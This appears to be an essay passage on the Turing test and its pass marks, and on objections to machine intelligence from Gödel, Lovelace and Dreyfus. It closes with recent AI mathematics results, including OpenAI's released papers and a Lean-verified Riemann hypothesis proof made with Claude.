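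This is a more direct reply to Traiger than to Sterrett, who says she never claimed to know which test Turing meant. Copeland has the better case on the historical question, because none of Turing's later descriptions requires the machine to pretend to be a woman. The word "man" on page 442 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Turing may have meant a human of either sex, as Sterrett finds plausible, though that reading does not require a woman either.

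Copeland's scoring keeps some of the advantages that Sterrett wants. It also compares separate sets of games, so a machine could do better than the man. But the man and the machine have different tasks, because he pretends to be a woman while the machine pretends to be human. Sterrett's version gives them the same task but does not completely remove the effect of the interrogator's skill, since an interrogator may be good at detecting machines and poor at detecting men.

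### The versions of 1948, 1951 and 1952

Turing's earliest version of the imitation game used chess. In the 1948 report he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He then suggested "a little experiment", which Proudfoot quotes in full in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. It needs three people and a "paper machine", a chess programme that a person carries out with pencil and paper. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B works the paper machine. C plays against either A or the machine, with the moves passed between two rooms, and may find it quite difficult to tell which. Turing added that he had done a less idealised form of this experiment.

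Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, ask why the human players had to be poor ones. They cite studies in which weaker players relied more on searching through possible moves, and stronger players more on recognising familiar positions. A poor player would therefore think more like the machine, and the experiment would show a human approximating a machine as much as the reverse. This fits Turing's view of intellectual activity as search. A simpler explanation is that he expected the paper machine to play "a not very bad game", so its weakness might have given it away beside a strong player, or to a strong opponent.

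In his BBC talk *Can digital computers think?*, broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing discussed whether a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain, but he did not describe a game with players and rules. He compared programming such a computer to writing a treatise on a desert island, where the writer would not have enough paper and would not know what to put on it.

Turing returned to the test in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a radio discussion with Newman, Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He replaced the single interrogator with a jury whose members should not be experts on machines. The jury questions one hidden player at a time, and the machine passes only if its pretence is "reasonably convincing". Turing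 also said he did not want to define thinking.

The jury has to judge many times, and sometimes the hidden player really is a man. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing saw a risk that jurors would call every player a machine "without proper consideration", to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. The three-party test avoids this problem because the interrogator questions a human and a machine at the same time and must say which is the human. The interrogator can also compare their answers to the same question, which the jury cannot do.

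### Three pass marks

In a three-party test, the machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human, so it equals the interrogator's error rate. People have judged win rates against three different benchmarks. Only one of them, the interrogator's error rate when the game is played between a man and a woman, comes from Turing's replacement question.

The baseline for the test comes from page 434 of Turing's paper. A machine does well enough if interrogators decide wrongly at least as often when it plays as they do when a man pretends to be a woman. Copeland and Proudfoot both read the test this way. Experimenters have to run the man-woman game to find the pass mark, because it is not a fixed number.

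The second mark is 50 per cent, the win rate expected by chance if interrogators cannot tell the players apart. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) defends this as better justified than 30 per cent. But when interrogators question one player at a time, a player that said nothing might also reach 50 per cent because they would have to guess, as *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) points out. An experiment with few games may also fail to detect a real difference from chance. The 2024 study therefore included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and counted a language model as passing only if the same experiment could show that ELIZA did worse than chance.

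The 30 per cent mark comes from a forecast on page 442 of Turing's paper. He predicted that by about 2000, computers would be programmed well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that neither the percentage nor the five minutes is part of the criterion itself. The organisers of a 2014 event nevertheless used the forecast as a pass mark when they announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test.

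Whether a machine passes can depend on the threshold chosen. Suppose interrogators play 1,000 games with a man and a woman and choose wrongly in 400, or 40 per cent. They then play 1,000 games with a machine and a human and mistake the machine for the human in 450, or 45 per cent. The machine beats both the man-woman baseline and the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast. But it falls short of the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because interrogators are still right 55 per cent of the time, and over 1,000 games that is very unlikely to be luck. If the machine had fooled them in 35 per cent of games, it would have met only the forecast figure.

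The 40 per cent in this example is close to the result of a real trial. In *Testing the Turing Test*, Adam, Hershberg and colleagues (2004) had 14 men and 14 women answer 15 fixed questions in writing, with the men pretending to be women. Ten female interrogators judged the answers in pairs and picked out the man 58 per cent of the time, so they were wrong about 42 per cent of the time. Adam and colleagues concluded that men fail the Turing test. That conclusion takes chance as the pass mark, but Turing's standard on page 434 is the man's own success rate, which the man cannot fall short of.

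The interrogators in that trial could not ask follow-up questions. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran the man-woman game as a live conversation with no time limit, and games averaged 24 minutes. Interrogators were wrong in 21 of 37 games, or 57 per cent. With so few games, the true error rate could easily be above or below 50 per cent, but if it is 57 per cent, the machine in the invented case would fail to meet the baseline here too.

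## The objection from the limits of formal logic

Logicians proved in the 1930s that for any machine there are questions it cannot answer correctly. Some people concluded that humans, who seem able to answer these questions, must be more than machines. Turing, who had proved one of these results himself, called this the mathematical objection. He expected most people who raised it to accept the imitation game as a basis for discussion, unlike those who objected on theological grounds.

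### Gödel's sentence

Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules so exact that a computer could check any proof in them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. According to the theorem, every consistent formal system that contains elementary arithmetic fails to prove some true arithmetical sentence.

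Gödel assigned a number to every formula and to every sequence of formulas. The relation between a proof and the formula it proves then became a relation between two numbers, which the system could express. He then constructed a sentence, G, which means that no number is the number of a proof of G. If the system proved G, that proof would have a number. The system could confirm this by calculation, so it would also prove that G is false. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since G means that no such proof exists, G is true.

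The system can reproduce this reasoning and prove that if it is consistent, then G holds. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which is impossible for a consistent system. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem. Much of the later dispute depends on this theorem.

### The machine that does the opposite

Turing's result of 1936 refers directly to machines and is easier to prove. In 1950 he illustrated it with a question that begins with the description of a machine and ends, "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" Suppose that a machine, H, always answers such questions correctly. An engineer could then build a machine, D, that contains a copy of H and can write out its own description. Whatever anyone asks D, it does the following:

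1. D gives H the description of D and asks whether D will ever answer "Yes" to any question.
2. If H answers "Yes", D answers "No".
3. If H answers "No", D answers "Yes".

If H answers "Yes", D answers "No" to everything, and if H answers "No", D answers "Yes", so H is wrong either way. Therefore no machine can answer every question of this kind correctly. Logicians usually state the result in terms of whether a machine will ever stop, and call it the halting problem.

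H may also never reply. D then waits forever and never answers "Yes", so the correct answer is "No". Anyone who knows that H never makes a mistake can work this out, although H cannot. This apparent advantage over H is the basis of the mathematical objection. But a second machine could have the same advantage, since a programmer could make it answer "No" when asked about D. Turing noted that one machine may answer questions that another cannot.

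The two theorems are closely connected. Benacerraf (2003) explains in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* that for every formal system there is a machine that prints all the system's theorems and nothing else, and that every theorem-printing machine corresponds to a formal system.

### From the theorem to the mind

Michael Polanyi, who helped to arrange the Manchester seminar of October 1949, discussed these results with Turing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. The best-known version of the argument came from an Oxford philosopher, Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. It has five steps:

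1. A machine works by definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. A machine that models the mind must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, such a machine cannot produce its own sentence G as true.
4. A human mind can see that G is true.
5. The mind is therefore not that machine. The same argument works against any other machine that someone proposes, so the mind is not a machine at all.

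Lucas argued that adding a random element does not help the machine, because the machine may choose at random only among steps that the rules allow. He accepted that engineers might build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mental behaviour, but denied that one machine could simulate all of it.

In a 1990 lecture published as *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 2003), Lucas explained why he had not used Turing's theorem. It shows that there is something a computer cannot do, but it is less obvious that a mind can do it, whereas Gödel's argument gives a reason to think that the Gödel sentence G is true.

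The Oxford mathematician Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The second book's version uses Turing's theorem. Suppose mathematicians have a procedure, A, for establishing that computations never stop, and that A is sound, meaning that it never leads to a false conclusion. Penrose constructed a computation that never stops, although A cannot establish this. Anyone who knows that A is sound can therefore know that this computation never stops. He concluded that no programme we could know to be sound would reproduce all of human mathematical ability. Unlike Lucas, who held that no mechanical explanation could fully explain the mind, Penrose thought the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, and that physicists would need a new theory to explain them.

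### Turing's two replies

Turing had answered the argument in 1950, before Lucas published his version. His short reply was that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect is free from such limits. He did not think this settled the matter, because we know that a machine's answer to the critical question must be wrong, and this gives us a feeling of superiority. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that outdoing one machine is not "triumphing simultaneously over all machines", since another machine might be cleverer still.

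Lucas answered that he was arguing about whether minds and machines are the same, not about which is superior. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, who believes that the mind is a machine, must move first by specifying a machine. Lucas then finds a sentence that this machine cannot prove. If the mechanist adds that sentence as an axiom, the result is a new machine with a new unprovable sentence. Even a machine that adds such sentences automatically and without end has a sentence it cannot prove.

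This is a good answer to Turing's second reply. If for every machine there is something that the mind can do and the machine cannot, then the mind is none of those machines, even if no mind can outdo them all at once. But it does not answer the first reply, because Lucas still has to show that the mind can see that the new sentence is true every time.

Turing had studied the same process in 1939. He started with a formal system for arithmetic, added the statement that it was consistent, then did the same for the enlarged system, and continued beyond any finite number of additions. The Stanford logician Feferman notes in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that Turing proved this method could reach every true sentence of the same logical form as G. However, no mechanical procedure fixed in advance can organise all the additions. Turing wrote that recognising the right ones takes intuition. Lucas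 cites this in support of his own argument, but admits that Turing did not conclude that the mind is more than a machine. When Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, suggested that a mind might also run out of ways to continue, Lucas fairly replied that this assumes the mind has a machine's limits, though his own argument assumes that it does not.

### Mistakes and consistency

A machine can prove that if it is consistent, its sentence G is true. To go further and conclude that G is true, a person must know that the machine is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that human beings might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply.

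Lucas replied that people are fallible rather than inconsistent. In standard logic, a system that contains a contradiction can prove every sentence, whereas people reject most sentences and correct their contradictions when they notice them. He compared human contradictions to a machine's occasional malfunctions. He also considered a machine that discards the longer of two conflicting proofs, but he thought this rule too arbitrary to resemble reasoning.

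Turing had already distinguished errors of functioning, in which a part fails, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine working as designed produces a false statement. A machine that generalises from experience will sometimes make errors of conclusion. It could print a falsehood, or even contradict itself, without going on to assert every statement, because its programme need not derive everything that follows from what it has printed. People who make mistakes in arithmetic may be machines of this kind.

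Lucas thought that a machine that corrects its own mistakes would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. Putnam (1995) disagreed in *Shadows of the mind*, a review of Penrose's book. He argued that a programme that simulates mathematicians must be able to withdraw claims, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programmes. Putnam is right about the mathematics, because the theorem concerns a list of sentences to which the machine only adds. The sentences that a self-correcting machine eventually stops revising need not form such a list.

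In a lecture on 20 February 1947, Turing had said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). In the example of H and D, an H that must never make a mistake can never answer the question about D. A machine that is allowed to make mistakes can guess, try a doubtful method or revise its answer, as a mathematician does. Turing's theorem rules out a machine that answers every question correctly, but it doesn't limit how well a fallible machine can do.

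### A machine that does not know which machine it is

Lucas thought it reasonable for people to assert their own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof within the system, and people can use informal arguments. They must also assume they are consistent in order to think at all, and they can resolve to remove any contradiction they find.

But Lucas's argument needs more than this general confidence in our own reasoning. Putnam accused him of confusing the ordinary statement that mathematicians' methods are consistent with the very complicated arithmetical statement that Gödel's technique would produce from a formal description of those methods. A person might rightly believe the first without knowing whether the second is true. Even if she were shown a huge programme that described her own reasoning, she might not recognise it.

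Benacerraf worked this out in detail. He considered a machine, W, and made three assumptions:

- I can prove that W contains elementary arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything W proves is something that I can prove.
- W can prove everything that I can prove, along with whatever follows from it logically.

These assumptions lead to a contradiction if I can prove only truths. By the second, everything W proves is true, so W is consistent, and I can prove that it is. The first lets me express W's consistency in the arithmetical form that Gödel's second theorem requires, and by the third, W can prove it too. But by that theorem, W cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. So at least one assumption must be false. Lucas rejected the third, but the second could be false instead, because I cannot prove what W's programme does. Benacerraf concluded that "if I am a Turing machine,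 then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one".

In *Satan stultified*, his reply to Benacerraf, Lucas (2003) called this version of mechanism empty, because he learns from it only that he is some machine or other. He insisted that the mechanist must specify the machine and say whether it can prove its sentence G. If it can, it is inconsistent and so cannot be Lucas. If it cannot, it is consistent, because there is at least one sentence it does not prove. G is then true, and Lucas knows this although the machine cannot prove it.

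The reply works against someone who names a particular machine and can answer questions about it. But mechanism could be true even if nobody could ever do this, just as a murder has a culprit even if the police never identify one. Lucas also receives extra information from the mechanist, and the machine could draw the same conclusion if it were given that information as a new premise. Lucas would say the new premise makes it a different machine, but he too would be relying on something he had not known before.

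### Penrose and the telephone book

Penrose thought it implausible that mathematicians unknowingly follow rules that they could not recognise as sound. In the 1989 book he argued that mathematicians do not accept results on the authority of obscure rules, because they must be able to reduce each step of a proof to something simple and obvious. This describes proofs reasonably well, but it does not show that the brain finds and checks them by a simple process.

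In 1994 he considered two main ways in which we might fail to see that the rules were sound. The rules might be simple enough for us to understand fully, but then he thought it would be very odd if we could not see their soundness. Or they might be too complicated for anyone to write down, but then, he argued, nobody could build artificial intelligence from them in practice.

Putnam pointed out that this leaves out a programme that people could write down but not understand, perhaps one the size of the New York telephone book. Each rule a mathematician consciously uses might be obviously sound, and the programme might generate exactly those rules, without anyone being able to tell from reading the programme that it does so. Turing expected something similar of his child machine, whose teacher would know very little about what was happening inside it.

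Penrose's 1994 book contains a second argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thought was more interesting than the first and had been widely ignored. In it, a person supposes "I am machine F". Because she trusts her own reasoning, she concludes that F is sound, and that it remains sound when this supposition is added as an axiom. The enlarged system has its own sentence G, which she now sees must be true if she is F. But the enlarged system should have been able to reach this conclusion too, so she cannot be F. Unlike the first argument, this one does not require her to examine F's programme. It does require her to be certain that her own reasoning is sound, whereas people normally have only modest confidence in theirs.

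Feferman found many technical errors in Penrose's account of the theorems. For example, Penrose wrote that adding a consistent system's sentence G to it always leaves it consistent. Feferman's counterexample starts with ordinary arithmetic and adds the false statement that arithmetic is inconsistent. The new system is consistent, because arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But its sentence G implies that arithmetic is consistent, so adding G produces a contradiction. Feferman did not think such errors were enough to defeat Penrose's argument. He found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said the argument did nothing to strengthen that view.

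### The critical question in the imitation game

Even if Lucas were right, an interrogator would find it very hard to use his result to identify a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that finding the critical question requires extremely detailed information about the machine's programme, which interrogators in the game do not have. The billion binary digits that Turing allowed for a good player would fill about 200,000 sheets of paper if written in decimal, at 1,500 digits to a sheet.

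If the interrogator did somehow obtain all this and put the question to both players, the human would not be able to answer it either. A machine programmed to imitate a person could say that it had no idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia also questions the assumption that a mind free from the machine's limit could answer every such question, since such a mind might have other limits.

Gödel's and Turing's theorems show that no machine can answer every mathematical question correctly, and that no consistent machine can prove all the truths of arithmetic. They do not show that people can do these things, or that a machine must do them to hold a conversation, learn, or prove new theorems, as AI systems have since done. Lucas came close to conceding this when he allowed that a sufficiently complicated construction might begin to have a mind of its own and answer its Gödel question correctly, though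 he would no longer have called it a machine.

### If the brain works continuously

The theorems concern discrete-state machines, which work in separate steps, and Turing agreed that the nervous system is not one. A small error in measuring the impulse that reaches a nerve cell may lead to a large error in predicting the impulse that leaves it. Critics could therefore argue that a digital computer cannot mimic a nervous system, since it has been shown to be able to imitate only other discrete-state machines.

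Turing replied that the interrogator could not take advantage of this difference. This was the purpose of his example of a digital computer that imitates a differential analyser by choosing at random among five values for π. He suggested these probabilities:

| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The average of these answers is 3.1406, close to the true value of about 3.1416. The interrogator does not know what the analyser would have printed on this occasion either, so the computer only has to give the right sort of answer.

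The Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that this is enough to show that a discrete-state machine can pass whenever a continuous one can. The doubt is justified because Turing's example is very easy. The analyser's errors stay small, whereas the objection was that the nervous system magnifies small errors. The computer also has to produce only one number, while in a conversation each answer must fit with the earlier ones, and nobody could write out a table of probabilities for all of them. The example does establish that imitation does not require exact prediction, since a person might have answered a question in many ways and a machine needs to find only one.

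The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that some people may believe only a continuous machine can really think. If a digital computer did well in the game, they would conclude that the game was a bad test. The encyclopedia suggests asking them why they are so confident, and cites the philosopher Ned Block, who argued that nothing in our concept of intelligence rules out a being with digital working parts.

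## The objection that machines only do what they are told

The objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do goes back to 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation of a French article about Babbage's Analytical Engine. She added notes that were longer than the article. The last note explained how the engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in many parts of mathematics, but it began with a warning against exaggerating the engine's powers. Lovelace wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform.

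In the next few lines, which people quote less often, Lovelace added that the engine could follow an analysis but could not anticipate any mathematical truths, and that its purpose was to make available what people already knew. She also expected it to help mathematicians indirectly, because they would see formulas in a new light when preparing them for the machine. Her remark was a caution about one machine, which existed only as a design.

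Douglas Hartree made a similar point in his 1946 letter to *The Times*. In his 1949 book he quoted Lovelace but conceded that her statement did not rule out electronic equipment that could "think for itself", or that could acquire a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. He called the possibility of such equipment a stimulating and exciting question, though the machines of the time did not seem to him to have this property. Turing quoted Hartree's concession in the *Mind* paper.

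Turing said he thoroughly agreed with Hartree, and went further. He argued that if some discrete-state machine can learn, the Analytical Engine could have mimicked it, given enough storage, enough speed and a suitable programme, because the Engine was a universal machine. In a sense, the Engine would then have been able to learn too. Turing doubted that this had occurred to Lovelace or Babbage. His argument shows that obedience to instructions is no evidence that a machine cannot learn, since a machine that learns would also be obeying its instructions, but it does not show that any discrete-state machine can learn.

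### Originality, novelty and surprise

Lovelace's phrase "whatever we know how to order it to perform" can mean that we know the steps or that we know the result. Someone who programmes the systematic search in Turing's number puzzle orders every step but may not know that the answer is 81. With a child machine, the programmer does not know the later steps either. So Lovelace's sentence can be true of the programme even when the result originates, in a fairly ordinary sense, with the machine.

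Turing treated the claim that a machine can never do anything really new as a variant of Lovelace's objection. He answered it with the proverb that there is nothing new under the sun. Who could be certain, he asked, that his own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known general principles? His reply implies that anyone who dismisses a machine's result because it grew out of the machine's training must also dismiss most human discoveries, but it does not prove that machines produce anything new.

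Turing preferred a third version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could answer it from experience. Machines surprised him very often. He would hastily assume that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result of the experiment. He expected his critic to say that such surprises came from a creative mental act of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. Turing replied that being surprised takes as much of a creative act when the cause is a person or a book.

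The critic is partly right. A faulty kettle can surprise its owner, and Turing's example concerns his own carelessness more than the machine's abilities. His better argument was that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to assume that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Though often useful, this assumption is false, and it leads people to think there is "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences".

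Anyone who can multiply knows enough to find the factors of 2^67 − 1, but nobody had known them before the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole, who presented them in 1903. They are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, and Cole reportedly said that finding them had taken him the Sundays of three years. He did this without adding anything to the rules of arithmetic. If working out consequences counts as an achievement for Cole, a critic needs a further reason to deny that it counts as one for a machine.

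### An atomic pile above critical size

Later in the paper, Turing returned to Lovelace's objection with two comparisons. If a person injects an idea into a machine, the machine might respond for a while and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Or the machine might be like an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, but most of these escape and the disturbance dies away. In a pile above a certain size, the disturbance very likely grows until it destroys the pile.

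The difference depends on how many further ideas each idea in a mind prompts on average. If the average is half an idea, one idea from outside leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or two ideas in all. If it is 0.9, the total is ten. If it is more than one, the expected total has no limit. A small change in the average near one therefore makes a very large difference to the total.

Turing thought that a fairly small proportion of people had "super-critical" minds, in which a single idea might lead to a whole theory. He thought most human minds were "sub-critical", and that animals' minds clearly were. He asked whether a machine could be made super-critical, but offered no proof that it could. He described such comparisons as "recitations tending to produce belief".

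The comparison with an atomic pile makes the objection more precise. Lovelace's followers assumed that no more can come out of a machine than people put in, but whether a pile produces more than it receives depends on its size. However, the analogy concerns the number of ideas, not their quality. A programme that keeps adding "or it is raining" to a true statement would be super-critical, but would never produce anything worth reading.

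### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

People also argued that humans cannot be machines, because machines follow rules and humans do not. Turing accepted that nobody can write rules for every situation. For example, a driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault may cause both to appear together. The driver may decide that stopping is safest, and that decision may cause further difficulty later.

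Turing reconstructed the argument as follows: if each man had a definite set of rules of conduct by which he regulated his life, he would be no better than a machine; there are no such rules, so men cannot be machines. The conclusion does not follow, just as the absence of rain does not prove that a street is dry, since someone may have washed it. Turing called the mistake an undistributed middle, but logicians would now usually call it denying the antecedent.

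Turing suspected that the argument seemed stronger than it was because it confused two kinds of rule. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can be aware of and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". He accepted that a being is some sort of machine if and only if such laws regulate its life, so if people had no laws of behaviour, they would not be machines. But we can find these laws only by observation, and no one can ever say we have searched enough to conclude that there are none.

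Turing supported this with a small programme he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict from these replies how it would answer a number they had not tried. At one question every two seconds, a thousand years of questioning would cover about 16 billion numbers, or roughly one in 630,000 of the possible inputs. Yet the programme followed exact rules, so failing to find the rules behind someone's behaviour is very poor evidence that there are none.

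### Dreyfus and the regress of rules

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed a stronger argument from informality, first in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and then in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He accepted that human bodies obey the laws of physics, so Turing's reply does not refute him. But he thought programmers could not use these laws, because calculating a person's behaviour from them would take far more computation than anyone could carry out. Programmers therefore had to work with facts and rules about everyday life, and Dreyfus argued that such rules could not cover every situation.

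Every rule holds only in normal circumstances, so anything that follows a rule must recognise whether it applies. Stopping is sensible when the red and green traffic lights are both on, unless a policeman is waving the cars through. A programmer can add a rule about policemen, but the machine then has to recognise a policeman and distinguish him from a man in fancy dress. Each new rule needs others to determine when it applies. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have bodies and purposes, and are already in a situation where some things matter and others do not. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules but stop relying on them as they become experts. For example, a learner driver changes gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver does it by feel.

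Dreyfus's argument avoids the fallacy Turing found, because Dreyfus was not trying to show that people are not machines. He concluded that programmes built from explicit rules would fail, and the labour that went into rule-based systems such as CYC suggests he had identified a real difficulty.

In 1967 some of Dreyfus's opponents answered him with Mac Hack, a chess programme written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It beat Dreyfus, who had scorned how badly computers played. He replied that he had only described the programmes of 1965. The game was good publicity but a poor test of his argument, because nothing outside the board matters in chess and so the regress does not arise.

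A better reply applies Turing's distinction to the machine too. A neural network's laws of behaviour are exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, none of which mentions policemen or traffic lights. Its developers never have to write down its rules of conduct. Dreyfus came to accept that his argument against explicit rules does not apply to networks, but he still doubted that a network without a human body and human needs would generalise from its examples as people do. That doubt is reasonable, but it concerns how well training works, and language models have weakened it considerably by handling all kinds of questions for which nobody wrote a rule.

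### What people had seen machines do

Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, using words properly, making mistakes, being the subject of its own thought, and doing something really new. He noted that people usually offer no support for such claims, and he thought that most of them rested on induction. A man has seen thousands of machines that were ugly, built for one narrow purpose, and useless for anything slightly different, so he concludes that all machines must be like this.

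Turing objected that the sample of machines was far too small. Most English children, he wrote, decide in the same way that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the machines' limits came from their tiny storage, and he thought the complaint that machines lack diversity of behaviour was another way of saying they had little storage. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare.

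Two of the items are easy to check now. Turing answered the claim that machines cannot make mistakes by distinguishing equipment faults from false conclusions, and machines now produce plenty of false conclusions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count three withdrawn proofs and 14 that needed repairs in a large release of mathematics by an AI model, and add that this is normal in research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an example from Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, at 0.05 per cent over a 40-day period, and described any estimate above 0.5 per cent as badly miscalibrated. The proof appeared in November 2026.

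The same episode bears on whether a machine can be the subject of its own thought. Turing wrote that when a machine solves an equation, the equation is its subject matter, at least to the people who work with it. In that sense a machine could also be its own subject matter, for example when it helps write its own programmes or changes its methods after observing its results. Claude reviewed its forecast and listed its errors, the largest of which was failing to treat the question as a hint that a proof might already exist. This review meets Turing's modest standard, though he admitted that the full claim depends on first showing that the machine has thoughts.

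Human forecasters had relied on a similar induction. Mowshowitz reports that in July they estimated a proof would come in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they estimated 2035.

Turing did not expect successes of this kind to convert many people. If someone shows that a machine can do one of these things and describes the method, critics think the method is "really rather base" because it has to be mechanical. He regarded many of the claims about what machines cannot do as disguised forms of the argument from consciousness.

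### The Lovelace Test

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's objection into a test. They thought that the Turing test rewards tricks for fooling interrogators, and they wanted one that only a machine that originates something could pass. A machine passes their Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. The output comes from processes that the machine can repeat, and is not the result of a chance hardware fault.
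3. The machine's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built a programme called Brutus that wrote short stories about betrayal. The stories could look creative, but Brutus fails the test because the two men knew exactly how it put them together. Turing's 1,000-unit programme also fails, because he could have explained any of its replies, even though they would have baffled everyone else.

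The test depends heavily on what counts as an explanation. If a record of every multiplication that leads to a sentence is enough, no digital computer will ever pass, because its designers can always produce one. If designers must explain in terms a person can follow why a language model used one approach rather than another, today's models often pass, and they can pass with nonsense as easily as with a good proof. Either way, the test measures how well designers understand their machine, not whether its output is original, since a complete account of the activity in Lovelace's brain as she wrote her notes would not make the notes less original.

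Mark Riedl, an American computer scientist, dropped the third condition in a 2014 version of the test. In his version, an evaluator asks for a certain kind of work, such as a story that meets requirements the evaluator chooses, and judges whether the machine has produced it. Mathematics allows a stricter check, because people can establish whether a problem was open beforehand, and a computer can check the proof.

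### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released hundreds of mathematical papers, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the 722 manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company gave the model. Leech and colleagues report that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or about 234 problems, and special cases of another 27 per cent. They judged at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. For 42 per cent of the problems, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

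Most of the 372 results were general proofs, which a machine cannot produce by checking individual cases, however many it tries. Only 78 were counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find that way.

People contributed little to the individual solutions beyond choosing the problems and writing the prompts. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI employees had done more of the writing for an earlier set of results in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then translated each argument into Lean.

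The model also relied on everything it had learnt from human mathematicians. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, discussed this reliance in an earlier OpenAI result, which disproved a conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports his observation that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that nobody had credited a human with the solution itself, and he thought nobody should. His argument is essentially Turing's reply about the seed planted by teaching.

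These results refute the claim that a machine can never do anything new, unless the critic defines novelty so strictly that human mathematicians never achieve it either. They also go against Lovelace's own explanation of her sentence, which was that the engine could not anticipate mathematical truths. The model did do what people told it to do, in the sense that they set it a problem and it solved it. But nobody knew which steps to tell it to take, and a research student whose supervisor suggests a topic is in much the same position.

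### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

People contributed much more to the most famous result of the year. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some easily located ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to X never differs from the best estimate by much more than the square root of X.

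In the summer of 2026 somebody asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported on 12 August that Claude could not, but that it had made significant progress on a related problem. Anthropic described such a result as an unintended by-product. Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them, and two of the company's mathematicians did so. Claude failed to do what it had been told but produced something else of value.

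One of those mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November, made with Claude and 17 million lines long in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement. Several proof checkers had accepted it, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

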